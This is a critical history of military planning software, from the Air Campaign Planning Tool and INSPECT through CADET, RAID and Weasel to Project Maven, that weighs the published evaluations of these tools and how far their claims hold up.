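DARPA and the company ISX built the Air Campaign Planning Tool (ACPT) for the Air Force staff and Checkmate. *Distributed, Collaborative, Knowledge Based Air Campaign Planning* (Maybury, 1995) reports that ACPT captured the process planners had used for Desert Storm.

A planner began with national interests, political objectives for the region and the theatre commander's military objectives. He then chose an action, such as "attack", an effect, such as "disrupt", and a centre of gravity. After that he picked targets, for instance every radar within 50 miles of a given point, and considered the forces he would need. The tool produced a master attack plan with a prioritised target list and an audit trail from each target back to its objective.

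*Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process* (Kingston and Lydiard, 1996) reproduces lists of objectives that Checkmate supplied from planning for military exercises against an imaginary coalition. The chain below uses slightly simplified wording from those lists. The links between levels are illustrative, and the target is invented.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| National aim | Provide for the stability of the region |
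| Theatre commander's objective | Neutralise petroleum production that supports the enemy's war effort |
| Air objective | Disrupt petroleum production that provides fuel to enemy forces |
| Air task | Disrupt or destroy remaining petroleum production and storage |
| Target | The distillation unit at a refinery near the front |

The exercise lists often had two versions of an air objective, one to disrupt something and one to destroy it. The choice matters because disabling a refinery for three weeks could take far fewer sorties than destroying it, and the country would have fuel again soon after the war.

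The same lists contained a separate objective of denying petroleum products to the enemy's population. The refinery would fit under that objective too, so dropping it might not change a commander's target list. An audit trail records the reason a planner gave for a target, but not whether he chose the target to meet the objective or found the objective afterwards to justify the target. The trail could also be weak at its highest level, because a planner who had received no national or theatre objectives could write them himself.

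Maybury credits ACPT's "continued daily use" to its high value and to the developers' access to a core set of experts. He gives no numbers, but Kingston and Lydiard provide some independent evidence of use. They found that planners had usually stopped putting campaign and military objectives in a separate document because they kept them in ACPT. This is better evidence of adoption than a count of installed workstations, though it does not show that ACPT changed which objectives planners chose.

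Kingston and Lydiard's description of the planning process is less reliable, because Checkmate reviewed it and disputed much of it. Checkmate wanted the process to come from doctrine and asked them to remove the "twist" that ACPT and a scheduling program had given the model. It also objected that the main task in planning was to turn the theatre commander's intent into a strategy, and that objectives merely made that strategy executable. If Checkmate was right, a tool that opened with a list of objectives could lead a staff to skip forming the strategy, the hardest part of planning.

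The time estimates also suggest that the important choices came early. Planners spent about half a day identifying enemy centres of gravity and one to three hours on air tasks. By Checkmate's estimate, they then identified and prioritised the targets, typically hundreds, in 30 to 60 minutes, which allows at most 12 seconds each for 300 targets. The former Air Force officers at ISX disagreed with Checkmate's estimate. One of them thought that identifying targets took a long time but little expertise, and said that work on automating it had already begun. On either view, a program that influenced the choice of centres of gravity would probably have affected the campaign more than one that sorted the final list.

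### Suggesting the next objective

A later program, the Strategy Development Assistant, did influence the early choices. After a planner selected an objective, the program used a library of templates to propose ways of breaking it down. Its developers had based the templates on one expert's theory of air warfare. In *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, Russ and Valente explain that they wanted to spare planners from starting with a blank sheet of paper. They had found planners wary of generative planning software such as SIPE, the planning engine in SOCAP.

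The program showed the assumptions behind each recommendation. In one example, it recommended defending friendly sea lanes because the enemy could damage them. It did not recommend defending them against attack from the sea, because it assumed the enemy had no naval forces in range. A planner who knew this assumption was wrong could correct it, and the recommendation would change. The planner could also override the recommendation without changing the assumption. The screen would still show the program's recommendation beside the planner's choice, and the program could warn the planner to review the decision if later information contradicted an assumption.

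This design is better than TATR's, which put the most debatable assumptions in a file that users had little reason to open. It would also have made the program's influence easy to study, since the screen separated recommendations from choices. Russ and Valente report no trial with planners. They expected that in an emergency a planner might let the program break down several levels of objectives and make his changes at the end, when he would have the least time to read the assumptions.

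### INSPECT

Valente and colleagues built INSPECT with Checkmate officers to check plans that people had written. They thank Colonel Plebanek, who had been uncomfortable with SOCAP as a "black box", for making the collaboration possible. The officers asked for a program that would make suggestions, encourage planners to think of alternatives, and give an explanation and a possible fix for every problem it reported.

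Planners typed their objectives into ACPT as ordinary sentences, which the program had to interpret before it could check a plan. Valente and colleagues therefore worked with the officers to develop a restricted grammar. An objective consisted of a verb, the thing it applied to, and optional limits of time, area, order or resources. Fewer than 30 verbs covered the objectives planners wrote. An editor offered valid ways to finish a sentence, but planners could still write free text.

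INSPECT's checks included the following. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| An objective has nothing above or below it | The plan includes the refinery but no reason to attack it |
| The plan lacks something that doctrine requires | No objective covers protecting friendly forces |
| An objective has too many parents | One task supports nine different objectives |
| The required order is impossible | Each of two attacks has to come before the other |
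| No suitable aircraft are available | The plan calls for jamming, but the force has no jamming aircraft |
| A sub-objective is broader than its parent | "Gain air superiority in the west" leads to "gain air superiority" |

The program listed every fault it found as a warning, a caution or a note, terms that pilots already knew. A warning needed immediate attention and a note was not critical. When the user selected an item, the program showed an explanation of the fault and possible fixes.

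According to Valente and colleagues, INSPECT found unintentional errors in every plan their experts produced, and these errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The claim is plausible, because the plans were large and officers edited them by hand. But the developers do not report how many errors INSPECT found, how serious they were, or how many false alarms it raised. An error could be a mission without aircraft, which would have mattered in a war, or a missing link on a diagram, which might not have.

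INSPECT influenced planners most clearly through its grammar, which changed how some of them wrote objectives whether or not anyone accepted the program's warnings. Working on the grammar made the officers explain how they wrote objectives, and they concluded that "conduct operations" should not be allowed because it could describe almost anything in an air campaign. The grammar also became an input to an Air Force effort to standardise objectives and tasks.

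Valente and colleagues argue for keeping people in control because people understand the wider context of a problem and can realise that their knowledge of it is out of date, which programs of the time could not do. They also thought that officers would not accept unexplained decisions in air campaigns, where lives were at stake. These are good reasons for not letting INSPECT rewrite a plan, but keeping people in control doesn't remove the risk of automation bias. Most of INSPECT's checks concerned the structure of the plan, so a badly conceived campaign could pass them all if its parts were linked correctly and it had enough aircraft. A tired officer who saw no warnings might take this as evidence that the plan was good.

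### Robustness and courses of action

Experienced planners judged plans on structure and on robustness, meaning roughly whether a plan would still work when something went wrong. They rejected computer-generated plans that were not robust. The company Klein Associates studied how planners made these judgments by watching joint exercises, interviewing planners and running a simulation with Pentagon staff. It used the results to build the Bed-Down Critic ("bed-down" is the military term for basing aircraft and their support).

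The Bed-Down Critic pointed out possible problems and vulnerable assumptions while officers were still writing the plan. A hypothetical plan might put all the tankers at one airfield in a country whose government may withdraw its permission. It would pass a structural check, because it has enough tankers and every objective has a parent, but an experienced planner would worry about the airfield at once. The timing of the advice probably mattered too, since moving aircraft is much easier before other parts of the plan depend on where they are.

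DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases project, a three-year, $34 million programme that ended in 1999, aimed to speed up the work of putting expertise into such programs. One of its test problems was to criticise courses of action for ground battles. The group behind INSPECT built PSMTool for this problem so that officers could add new checks themselves. To add a check that each task had enough troops, an officer would answer a few questions about the check, then specify how to estimate the required and available force ratios.

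Valente and colleagues tried the tool at Fort Leavenworth with four Army officers who had received one day of training. Each added two checks with the tool and two without it, and half used the tool first. With the tool, they added more checks, worked faster and made fewer errors. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience and only a 45-minute introduction, added two checks in about the same time as the others. These results were encouraging because the Army War College project of the 1980s had needed a knowledge engineer to question officers about every step, but the experiment was tiny, and Valente and colleagues called the results preliminary.

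Another team built Disciple-COA, which learned general rules from an expert's examples and explanations. In *An Innovative Application from the DARPA Knowledge Bases Programs*, Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues (2001) describe importing definitions from Cyc, a large store of general knowledge, and then teaching the program how an expert criticises a plan. Disciple-COA's developers report in *Disciple-COA* that it acquired knowledge fastest and solved problems best in DARPA's evaluation. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, afterwards described Disciple as only a research prototype.

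These tests measured how quickly officers could teach a program and how well it then criticised plans. Researchers could have tested whether the program improved decisions by giving staffs a plan with deliberate faults and comparing how many they corrected with and without its help.

### Effects-based operations

None of these critics could determine whether bombing the refinery would make the region more stable. In a study for the Air Force's Air University, Ehrhard used "mechanism" to mean a strategist's theory of how an air attack leads to a political outcome. He included outcomes at home and in third countries as well as in the country under attack.

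Advocates of effects-based operations argued that planners should start with the change they wanted in an enemy's behaviour or capability and work back to the actions that might cause it. David Deptula, one of Glosson's planners in 1991, became a leading advocate. His standard example was the attack on Iraq's air defence operations centres. Destroying each bunker would have taken many bombs, but a few could make the staff stop working there, which freed aircraft for other targets. Planners could check this result fairly easily by seeing whether the air defences still worked together, but it was much harder to predict whether a government would give up territory.

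In the 1990s researchers developed influence nets to predict the effects of military actions. An influence net is a diagram of statements that may be true or false, with arrows from causes to effects. Experts estimate how strongly each cause influences its effect, and a program calculates how likely the final effect is if the commander takes a given set of actions.

A small invented example has three statements:

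- *A*: the air force attacks the enemy's communications.
- *B*: the enemy leader loses contact with his army.
- *C*: the leader agrees to withdraw.

The experts think that the attack would raise the probability of *B* from 10% to 80%. They put the probability of *C* at 50% if the leader loses contact and 20% if he doesn't. With the attack, the probability of withdrawal is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.

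Without it, the probability is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23.

The attack therefore adds 21 percentage points. Now suppose that other experts accept everything except the estimate of how the leader would react to losing contact with his army:

| Chance he withdraws if he loses contact | With attack | Without attack | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 23% | +21 |
| 30% | 28% | 21% | +7 |
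| 10% | 12% | 19% | −7 |

In the last row, the experts think that a leader who can't reach his generals is less likely to agree to anything, so the attack makes withdrawal less likely. In a chain like this, the attack's effect is the change in *B* multiplied by the difference *B* makes to *C*. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Engineers can estimate the 0.7 from the layout of the network and the accuracy of the bombs. The 0.3 determines whether the attack helps at all, but it is a guess about how one man will react to something that may never have happened to him before.

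Larger nets need many more guesses. A statement with ten possible causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, each needing its own probability. Influence nets reduced this to about 21 numbers, a baseline for the statement and two strengths for each cause, and used a formula to calculate the rest. This made the models practical, but the formula was itself an assumption that few users would have examined. Another approach was to model how the adversary thinks. *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (Kulick and Davis, 2003) collects work of this kind for effects-based planning, including a model built top-down from theory.

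These models still helped people see what they disagreed about. Two planners arguing about bombing the communications network might discover that they agreed about the network and disagreed only about the leader. The danger was that a commander would see "44%" on a slide and treat it like a weaponeering estimate.

### Exercises and the 2008 decision

Researchers from George Mason University took a program of this kind, CAESAR II/EB, to war games at the Naval War College. US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the services, tried effects-based planning on a much larger scale in its 2002 exercise Millennium Challenge. Its staff also used operational net assessment, an attempt to describe an adversary's political, military, economic and social systems and the links between them.

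Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, used missiles and small boats to sink much of the American fleet in the simulation. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. One surprise in an artificial exercise is weak evidence against a planning method, but the staff's detailed picture of the enemy had evidently not prepared it for a fairly simple attack. Effects-based methods spread anyway, and headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan set up staff sections to plan and assess effects.

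In August 2008 General James Mattis, who then led Joint Forces Command, ordered it to stop using effects-based operations, operational net assessment and a related method called system-of-systems analysis in its work on training, doctrine and education. He argued in his memorandum that the methods required more knowledge of the enemy than any staff could have, and depended on people and societies reacting predictably. He also thought they encouraged headquarters to micromanage, and that their vocabulary confused the people who had to carry out orders. He cited Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006, where he thought similar ideas had contributed to unclear orders. Mattis wanted commanders to state their intent plainly and let subordinates work out how to achieve it.

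The Air Force officers Carpenter and Andrews replied in 2009 that effects-based operations had proved effective in combat, beginning with Desert Storm. In their view, Joint Forces Command had overloaded a sound idea with elaborate processes, and Mattis had mistakenly blamed the idea itself. Van Riper sided with Mattis and thought nothing in effects-based operations was worth keeping.

Mattis accepted that effects-based methods could work for targeting closed systems, such as a power grid, where analysts can measure the results, so the disagreement was narrower than it looked. In the example above, this would cover the attack's effect on communications but not the leader's reaction. Mattis's objection to predicting that reaction seems right as far as it concerns precise probabilities. But any commander who bombs a communications network to make a government withdraw is predicting how that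 government will react, even if he doesn't assign a probability.

His order covered only Joint Forces Command. The Air Force kept an effects-based approach in its own doctrine, so its planners went on linking targets to the effects they wanted.

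## Computer-written battle plans compared with staff plans, 1997–2012

While joint staffs argued about predicting how governments would react, the US Army was paying for software to predict how a single battle would go. CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) took a commander's outline of an attack and worked out which units would do what, when, by which route and with what losses. The Carnegie Group, a company, began developing it in 1996, according to Ground, Kott and Budd's *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*. CADET's developers later compared its plans with ones that Army staffs had written for the same battles. The builders of TEMPLAR and SOCAP had reported no such comparison.

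### How CADET filled in an outline

CADET automated most of the wargaming of a course of action, which usually takes three or four officers two to eight hours. The officers record the result, including all supporting tasks, in a synchronization matrix, a table with time along the top and functions such as manoeuvre, artillery and supply down the side.

An officer using CADET entered between 2 and 20 main tasks, including the enemy's. About 20 seconds later, a laptop produced a plan of up to 500 actions (Kott, Budd and colleagues, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, 2016).

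The parts of such a plan depend on each other. If a battalion takes a longer road to stay out of sight, it arrives later, perhaps after the enemy, and then has to fight for ground it could have taken unopposed. It loses men and uses ammunition in the fight, which may rule out its next task. CADET therefore built the plan in rounds. In each round it added 10 to 20 actions, about 5% of the finished plan, and worked out their routes, times and use of resources before adding more. The developers found that much larger or smaller rounds gave worse plans.

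Within a round, the program started with the task that had the least room in the schedule or the highest priority. It used a rule to break the task into smaller actions. A standard shortest-path algorithm found routes over a network of passable ground, favouring speed or cover as required. The program then narrowed the times at which each action could start, assigned the action to a suitable available unit, and recorded the expected losses and the fuel and ammunition used. The unit began its next task with its remaining strength, fuel and ammunition.

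Kott and colleagues give the example of a forward passage of lines, in which one brigade moves through the positions of another to attack the enemy beyond. Both brigades are crowded together and make a good target for artillery. The rule for this task searches for enemy guns in range, and if it finds any, the plan grows as follows:

| Step | Action added | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The first brigade passes through the second | After its march to the position |
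| Enemy reaction | Artillery fires on the crossing points | Starts 15 to 30 minutes before the passage |
| Counteraction | Locate the enemy guns | Starts with the enemy fire |
| Counteraction | Fire on the enemy guns | Starts and ends with the enemy fire |

Suppose, with invented times, that the passage can start between 2:15 and 3:00 hours into the operation, so the enemy fire can start between 1:45 and 2:45. If the enemy guns cannot be in range before 2:00, CADET keeps only the overlap, 2:00 to 2:45, and looks for friendly artillery that is free to return fire then. If every battery is busy, it flags the conflict and continues planning. The officer might move another task or accept the risk.

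This is an improvement on SOCAP, whose planning engine ignored dates and treated every constraint as absolute. But CADET compared few alternatives. It stopped each chain after the counteraction and did not go back to check whether a sensible enemy would have chosen the reaction it had assumed. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that if the enemy would not have chosen that reaction, a large part of the plan could be wrong.

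To estimate losses in an attack, CADET adapted a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. The attacker's loss rate is proportional to

(defender's strength × terrain factor × defender's posture factor ÷ attacker's strength)^0.41,

and the defender's is proportional to the same ratio raised to the power −0.41. Doubling the attacking force therefore cuts its loss rate by about 25% and raises the defender's by about 33%. Dupuy's original version gave results that users did not expect, so the developers changed the equations and coefficients to match the estimates of panels of officers. The losses in a CADET plan were thus partly a record of what officers already believed about battle.

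Users could also watch the program build the plan about ten tasks at a time and step in between rounds. They typically did this only a few times. Once they trusted the program, they let it write the whole plan before looking at it, so the chance to intervene early mattered less in practice than in the design.

### The ICCES experiment

In fiscal year 2000, an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth linked CADET with other programs in a system called ICCES (Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System). Officers drew a course of action in one program and described it in sentences in another, and CADET then produced the detailed plan. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) report the experiment in *AI on the Battlefield*.

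Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part, with 11 to 23 years of service. They had four hours of training on the first day, and the researchers then split them into two groups of four with roughly equal skills. On the second day one group planned a brigade operation by hand and the other used ICCES. On the third day they swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a full synchronization matrix for the one it liked best. (Kott and colleagues' later account has two teams of eight, but the 2002 report is closer to the event and describes the groups in detail.)

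Observers timed the planning, but Rasch and colleagues do not report the times, only that the wargaming step "could potentially be shortened by several hours". Drawing and describing the course of action was perhaps no faster than on paper, so any time savings came later, when CADET used that information to write the detailed plan.

Plans from the two methods had about the same estimated friendly losses and mission completion time. Officers using ICCES changed only 10–15% of the entries in the matrix, which Rasch and colleagues take as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest. But the officers may also have left entries alone because they had trouble understanding the matrix, which was far larger and more detailed than the ones they were used to. Rasch and colleagues suspect that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but badly as a way to explain someone else's.

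The officers also wanted to enter the sketch and the description in a single step, and to have one simple way to write the description instead of the flexible tool they had. They wanted changes in the matrix to carry back to the sketch, which ICCES could not do.

Rasch and colleagues state that the results have no statistical weight, because there were too few trials and the groups' personalities, teamwork and memory of the training could all have affected the results. In their abstract, they nevertheless conclude that the experiment "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command and confirmed that the technology was ready for near-future deployment. A two-day experiment with eight officers can't support either conclusion. The plans made with ICCES were no less imaginative, but the officers had invented the courses of action themselves, so there was little reason to expect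 a difference.

### Judges rate the plans

In a separate test of plan quality, the developers took five brigade attack plans that Army staffs had written in exercises and had CADET write a plan from each of the same five outlines. A retired officer edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries.

The ten plans then went into 20 packages, with each plan appearing once in its original style and once in disguise. To disguise them, the researchers corrected the spelling and standardised the terms in copies of the staff plans, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of CADET's. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, were each asked to grade four packages. They did not know how each plan was produced, and no judge saw two from the same scenario. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and for completeness, with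 5 meaning typical of current practice, and also compared it in words with the plans they usually saw.

| | CADET | Staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all packages | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Average grade, original style only | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Work per plan | About 0.4 person-hours | About 16 person-hours |

CADET's plans did better than the staff plans in two scenarios, worse in two and equally well in one. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET wrote plans almost two orders of magnitude faster than the staff did, without loss of quality.

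The figures in fact give a ratio of about 40, and they somewhat overstate CADET's speed. Nobody had timed the five staffs, so the 16 hours is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises. CADET's time excludes entering the outline, on the assumption that a future headquarters would receive it digitally. With an hour added for this step, CADET would still be more than ten times faster.

The claim about quality is weaker. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gives 36 sets of grades, or 18 for each kind of plan. The standard deviation was about 2, so if the grades were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the averages would be about 1.3 points. The result is consistent with CADET's plans being anywhere from a point and a half worse than the staffs' to a point better, so it rules out only a large difference in quality.

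Staff plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 overall, so the copies tidied as a disguise must have averaged about 4.9. By the same arithmetic, CADET's plans fell to about 4.0 when the researchers added mistakes. Neat presentation seems to have affected the grades more than whether a computer or a staff wrote the plan. Each group had about nine sets of grades, so this could be chance, but the judges were probably grading presentation as well as tactics.

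### What a good grade on paper proves

An experienced officer reading a matrix can see that the plan puts a battalion in two places at once or fails to refuel it. The grades are therefore fair evidence that CADET's plans did not contain many more mistakes of this kind than staff plans did. They are not much help in judging who would have won, because the enemy in a CADET plan reacted as the program's rules predicted. A judge who had learned the same doctrine would probably find those reactions sensible, even though a real enemy might act differently. The judges also had no way to grade the understanding that a staff gains by writing its own plan.

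Both tests concerned brigades, which have several thousand soldiers and fight battles within a campaign planned by others. CADET's rules covered tasks such as laying a minefield or crossing a friendly unit's lines. An officer had already outlined the plan by deciding what to attack and roughly how, which is the part of the work most like campaign design. The tests therefore support using software to fill in and check the details of a campaign plan, where the work is similar, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a program could choose a campaign's objectives or their order. The language-model planners of the 2020s attempted more of the outline.

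DARPA and two Army laboratories tried CADET in their own projects. Kott and colleagues describe field use as a prospect, and they report no operation that a unit planned with CADET.

### Weasel and the missing enemy option

A CADET plan depended heavily on which enemy actions the officer had entered. The program Weasel was meant to help officers list those actions, because its developers had seen even expert analysts overlook possibilities or keep an assumption after the situation changed. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe how the program arranged enemy units on a simplified map of routes and defensible lines.

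The user entered into Weasel the enemy's mission and units, how far forward they seemed to be, and where their main defence lay. The user could also switch some rules of enemy behaviour on or off, such as whether the enemy would defend every route, and could read the other rules but not change them. Weasel then listed every arrangement of enemy units that fitted these inputs and rules. For an armoured battalion defending two routes, one set of assumptions left six possible arrangements. The method is simple, and its strength is that the program checks every combination, while a person may tire or forget one.

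Eighteen members of the armed forces tested Weasel on three scenarios. Hayes and colleagues counted the five with at least six years' experience as experts. Participants sometimes saw Weasel's set of enemy options before writing their own and sometimes only afterwards. Two evaluators then scored each set, and their scores agreed closely.

Weasel improved the average score significantly. The gain came from the 13 less experienced participants, whose work with Weasel was about as good as the experts'. The experts did not improve significantly.

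For the third scenario, the researchers chose a problem that Weasel handled badly. Its list left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Engineers call a program brittle when it fails like this on a case that its model does not fit. Average scores with Weasel still did not fall, but five participants made the same omission when using it (Hayes and colleagues also give this number as three), compared with one working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and the study had only five experts in total.

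The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but this looks like automation bias. This kind of bias is hard to see in averages, because a staff's list of enemy options can be slightly better overall and the commander may still lose the battle if the list omits the option the enemy chooses.

An earlier study of flight planning had suggested, as a remedy, having people work on the problem before seeing the computer's answer. This didn't seem to help with Weasel, since four of the five people who repeated its mistake had written their own answers first. Hayes and colleagues recommended training users to treat such programs as fallible sources of suggestions, though they wondered whether that would work.

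### RAID and a live opponent

By 2005 Alexander Kott, one of CADET's developers, was at DARPA working on RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). In *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, Kott and Ownby (2005) wrote that tools like CADET filled in the details of a battle a human had imagined. The tools made no allowance for fear, error, deception, or the possibility that the enemy might guess the plan and act on it.

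RAID was meant to predict what urban guerrillas would do next and suggest how to respond. One part used a probability network to infer each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour. Another treated the fight as a game and searched for good moves for both sides, using rules of thumb to avoid examining every possibility. A third looked for feints and hidden forces.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments with RAID. Unlike CADET's judges, the participants fought the battles in an Army simulation. An American force of 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 three-man teams of insurgents in one square kilometre of city. Experienced players controlled the insurgents and could do as they liked. The same American commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts in operations and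 intelligence. The insurgent players were not told whether he was using RAID or the staff.

A scoring formula gave points for progress towards the mission, enemy killed, and avoiding friendly and civilian losses. RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. If RAID and the staff were equally likely to score higher in each pair, RAID would win at least 11 about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points and the staff 72.3, and Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, well below the usual 95%. They still claim statistically significant evidence that RAID was as effective as the staff. As with CADET, the results suggest no large difference in either direction.

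RAID's average error in predicting where enemy teams would go was half the staff's. RAID also spotted unenthusiastic teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner and detected four of nine feints, while the staff detected three. But both sides could see every unit on the map throughout these games, a very generous assumption for a fight against guerrillas. Ownby and Kott planned to drop this assumption in the next phase and give each side only about a quarter of the initial information.

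The experiment could not measure how far a commander would have trusted RAID, because the rules required him to follow its general recommendations, though this was a reasonable way to test the advice itself. In one anecdote about its influence, RAID identified a "cowardly" enemy team on the American flank, and the commander decided not to reinforce the flank and kept moving towards his objective. The team never attacked. Few of the earlier programs' developers had reported such a clear case of a prediction changing a decision, but this one happened in a game where the organisers had told some enemy teams which emotions to act out.

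DARPA planned to end the programme by connecting RAID to the Army's main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System. According to a draft encyclopedia entry, *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, the programme ran from 2004 to 2008, and by 2021 its game-solving technology had gone into 18 further projects for the armed services and other defence agencies. The technology attracted research funding for a long time, but that does not show that a commander ever used it in an operation. RAID's half-hour forecasts of street fighting are also further from campaign design than anything CADET did.

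DARPA's Deep Green, a related programme that began late in the decade, was more ambitious. A brigade commander would sketch several options, and a fast simulation would play them against possible enemy moves to produce a branching set of futures. During the real battle, another program would estimate which branches were becoming more likely and warn the commander to prepare a decision before he needed it. This addressed a weakness of CADET, which produced a plan but left the officer to notice when events had made it obsolete. Predicting the branches would have required good models of both sides, and errors in those models would have affected which decisions the commander thought he faced. The programme has ended, and there seems to be no public comparison with an unaided staff or public account of a headquarters using the whole system in an operation.

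## Project Maven from image analysis to target selection, 2017–2025

CADET and RAID could plan around an enemy only after someone had supplied its location. In a real war, that information has to come from reports, intercepted signals and images, and by the 2010s American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Some of the footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to review the footage with software. Within a few years, the project had produced a system that soldiers used to nominate targets, choose weapons and send orders to fire.

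### From rules to labelled pictures

TATR's rule for parked aircraft used the number standing in the open at each airfield, which a person had to count from photographs. No targeteer could have written a rule for doing this, because people can recognise an aircraft in a picture without being able to explain how in terms a computer can use.

Programmers train image detectors on examples. People draw boxes around the vehicles in thousands of pictures and label each box. The detector predicts where the vehicles are, and a training program compares the predictions with the labels. The program then slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* reports that the first training sets contained 150,000 hand-labelled images by December 2017.

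For each object it finds, a detector gives a position, a label such as "truck", and a score for how well the object fits the label. Someone has to set the minimum score for an object to appear on an analyst's screen. A lower threshold catches more trucks but also mislabels more sheds and rocks as trucks. This choice can shape a target file as much as TATR's cut-offs shaped its list. If the detector keeps mistaking water tankers for missile launchers, developers have no rule to edit, so they usually train it on more pictures of both.

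A detector also does a different job from TATR. It can count the aircraft on an airfield, but the count does not show whether the airfield is worth attacking.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The project's first director was Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. The Army initially paired him with a military intelligence brigade, but he wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how Cukor found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. The corps wanted the software for artillery. This use caused friction because it diverted money and technology meant for intelligence analysis.

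Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over as the main industry partner. "Maven" has since referred to both Project Maven, the whole programme including the image detectors, and the Maven Smart System, the platform built mainly by Palantir that uses the detectors' output. The first use of Maven in Somalia and Syria predates Palantir's involvement, so it is evidence only about the detectors.

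The corps developed the platform through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. Every 90 days, developers delivered changes and soldiers tried them. At least 21 companies took part, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments. TEMPLAR's developers had met their users too late. Probasco's account suggests that the corps avoided this problem, because soldiers who saw a detector perform worse as the weather changed could tell the developers and have them improve it.

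C4ISRNET reported that General Michael Kurilla, who had championed the work at the corps, took elements of Maven to US Central Command when he moved there. By 2024 the command's version drew on 179 data sources, and by May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users across the US military.

### Following one detection

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes soldiers of the corps at a command post in North Carolina in the summer of 2020, reviewing satellite images that a program had searched for targets. The program proposed a decommissioned tank, the soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the corps's first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

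In the later system, a similar tank would go through these steps:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible tank | Check the label |
| Combine | Shows radar, video, signals and reports on one map | Look for other evidence |
| Nominate | Passes the record from analysts to the people choosing targets | Decide whether the tank is a lawful target and worth attacking |
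| Pair | Proposes and ranks units or aircraft that could attack it | Compare the options and pick one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Order | Sends the target data and fire order to the artillery | Fire |
| Assess | Stores the damage reports | Judge the damage |

The evidence for these steps varies. Probasco interviewed soldiers and developers and watched one exercise. CSIS relied on the Pentagon's public demonstrations for the steps in which a user selects a target, compares ways of attacking it and orders the strike. For other functions, it relied on unpublished Palantir documentation, which lists six basic capabilities. The one closest to campaign design is "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution", but CSIS gives no independent account of how it works.

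In the demonstrations, users compared the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. These criteria are sensible for scheduling but could also affect who gets hurt. Suppose a rocket launcher can hit the tank in four minutes and an aircraft needs twenty. A ranking by time would put the rocket first, though the aircraft's crew could look at the area before releasing a smaller bomb. A commander might approve the rocket without having considered the aircraft.

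Much of the benefit probably came from putting the data in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor estimated that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Like DART in the Gulf crisis, the platform replaced much clerical work, which would have saved time even without a detector.

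CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. It gives no measurement of either.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Probasco's August 2024 report, and Army Times, in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, and other outlets soon repeated it.

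Probasco wrote that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets. She did not define performance or give the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either group, so the two could have matched in speed, volume or something else. Kurilla judged the project by targeting efficiency, which also suggests that nobody designed the comparison to measure the quality of the decisions.

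The date is also uncertain, since CSIS assigns the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022. They also make a stronger claim, that 20 people did work that had required 2,000. They refer to a joint analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which may have measured more than Probasco published.

Even with good measurements, the two groups would be hard to compare. The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy that tried to hide and shoot back, whereas the corps used practice targets in an exercise. The count of 20 covers the targeting cell, but not the company engineers, the people who labelled the images or the agencies that operated the satellites. It is less clear whom the 2,000 includes. They may have been the staff of a much larger headquarters that supported the cell. Satellites and networks also improved over the two decades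 between the groups, so even a real hundredfold reduction in staff would not all be due to AI.

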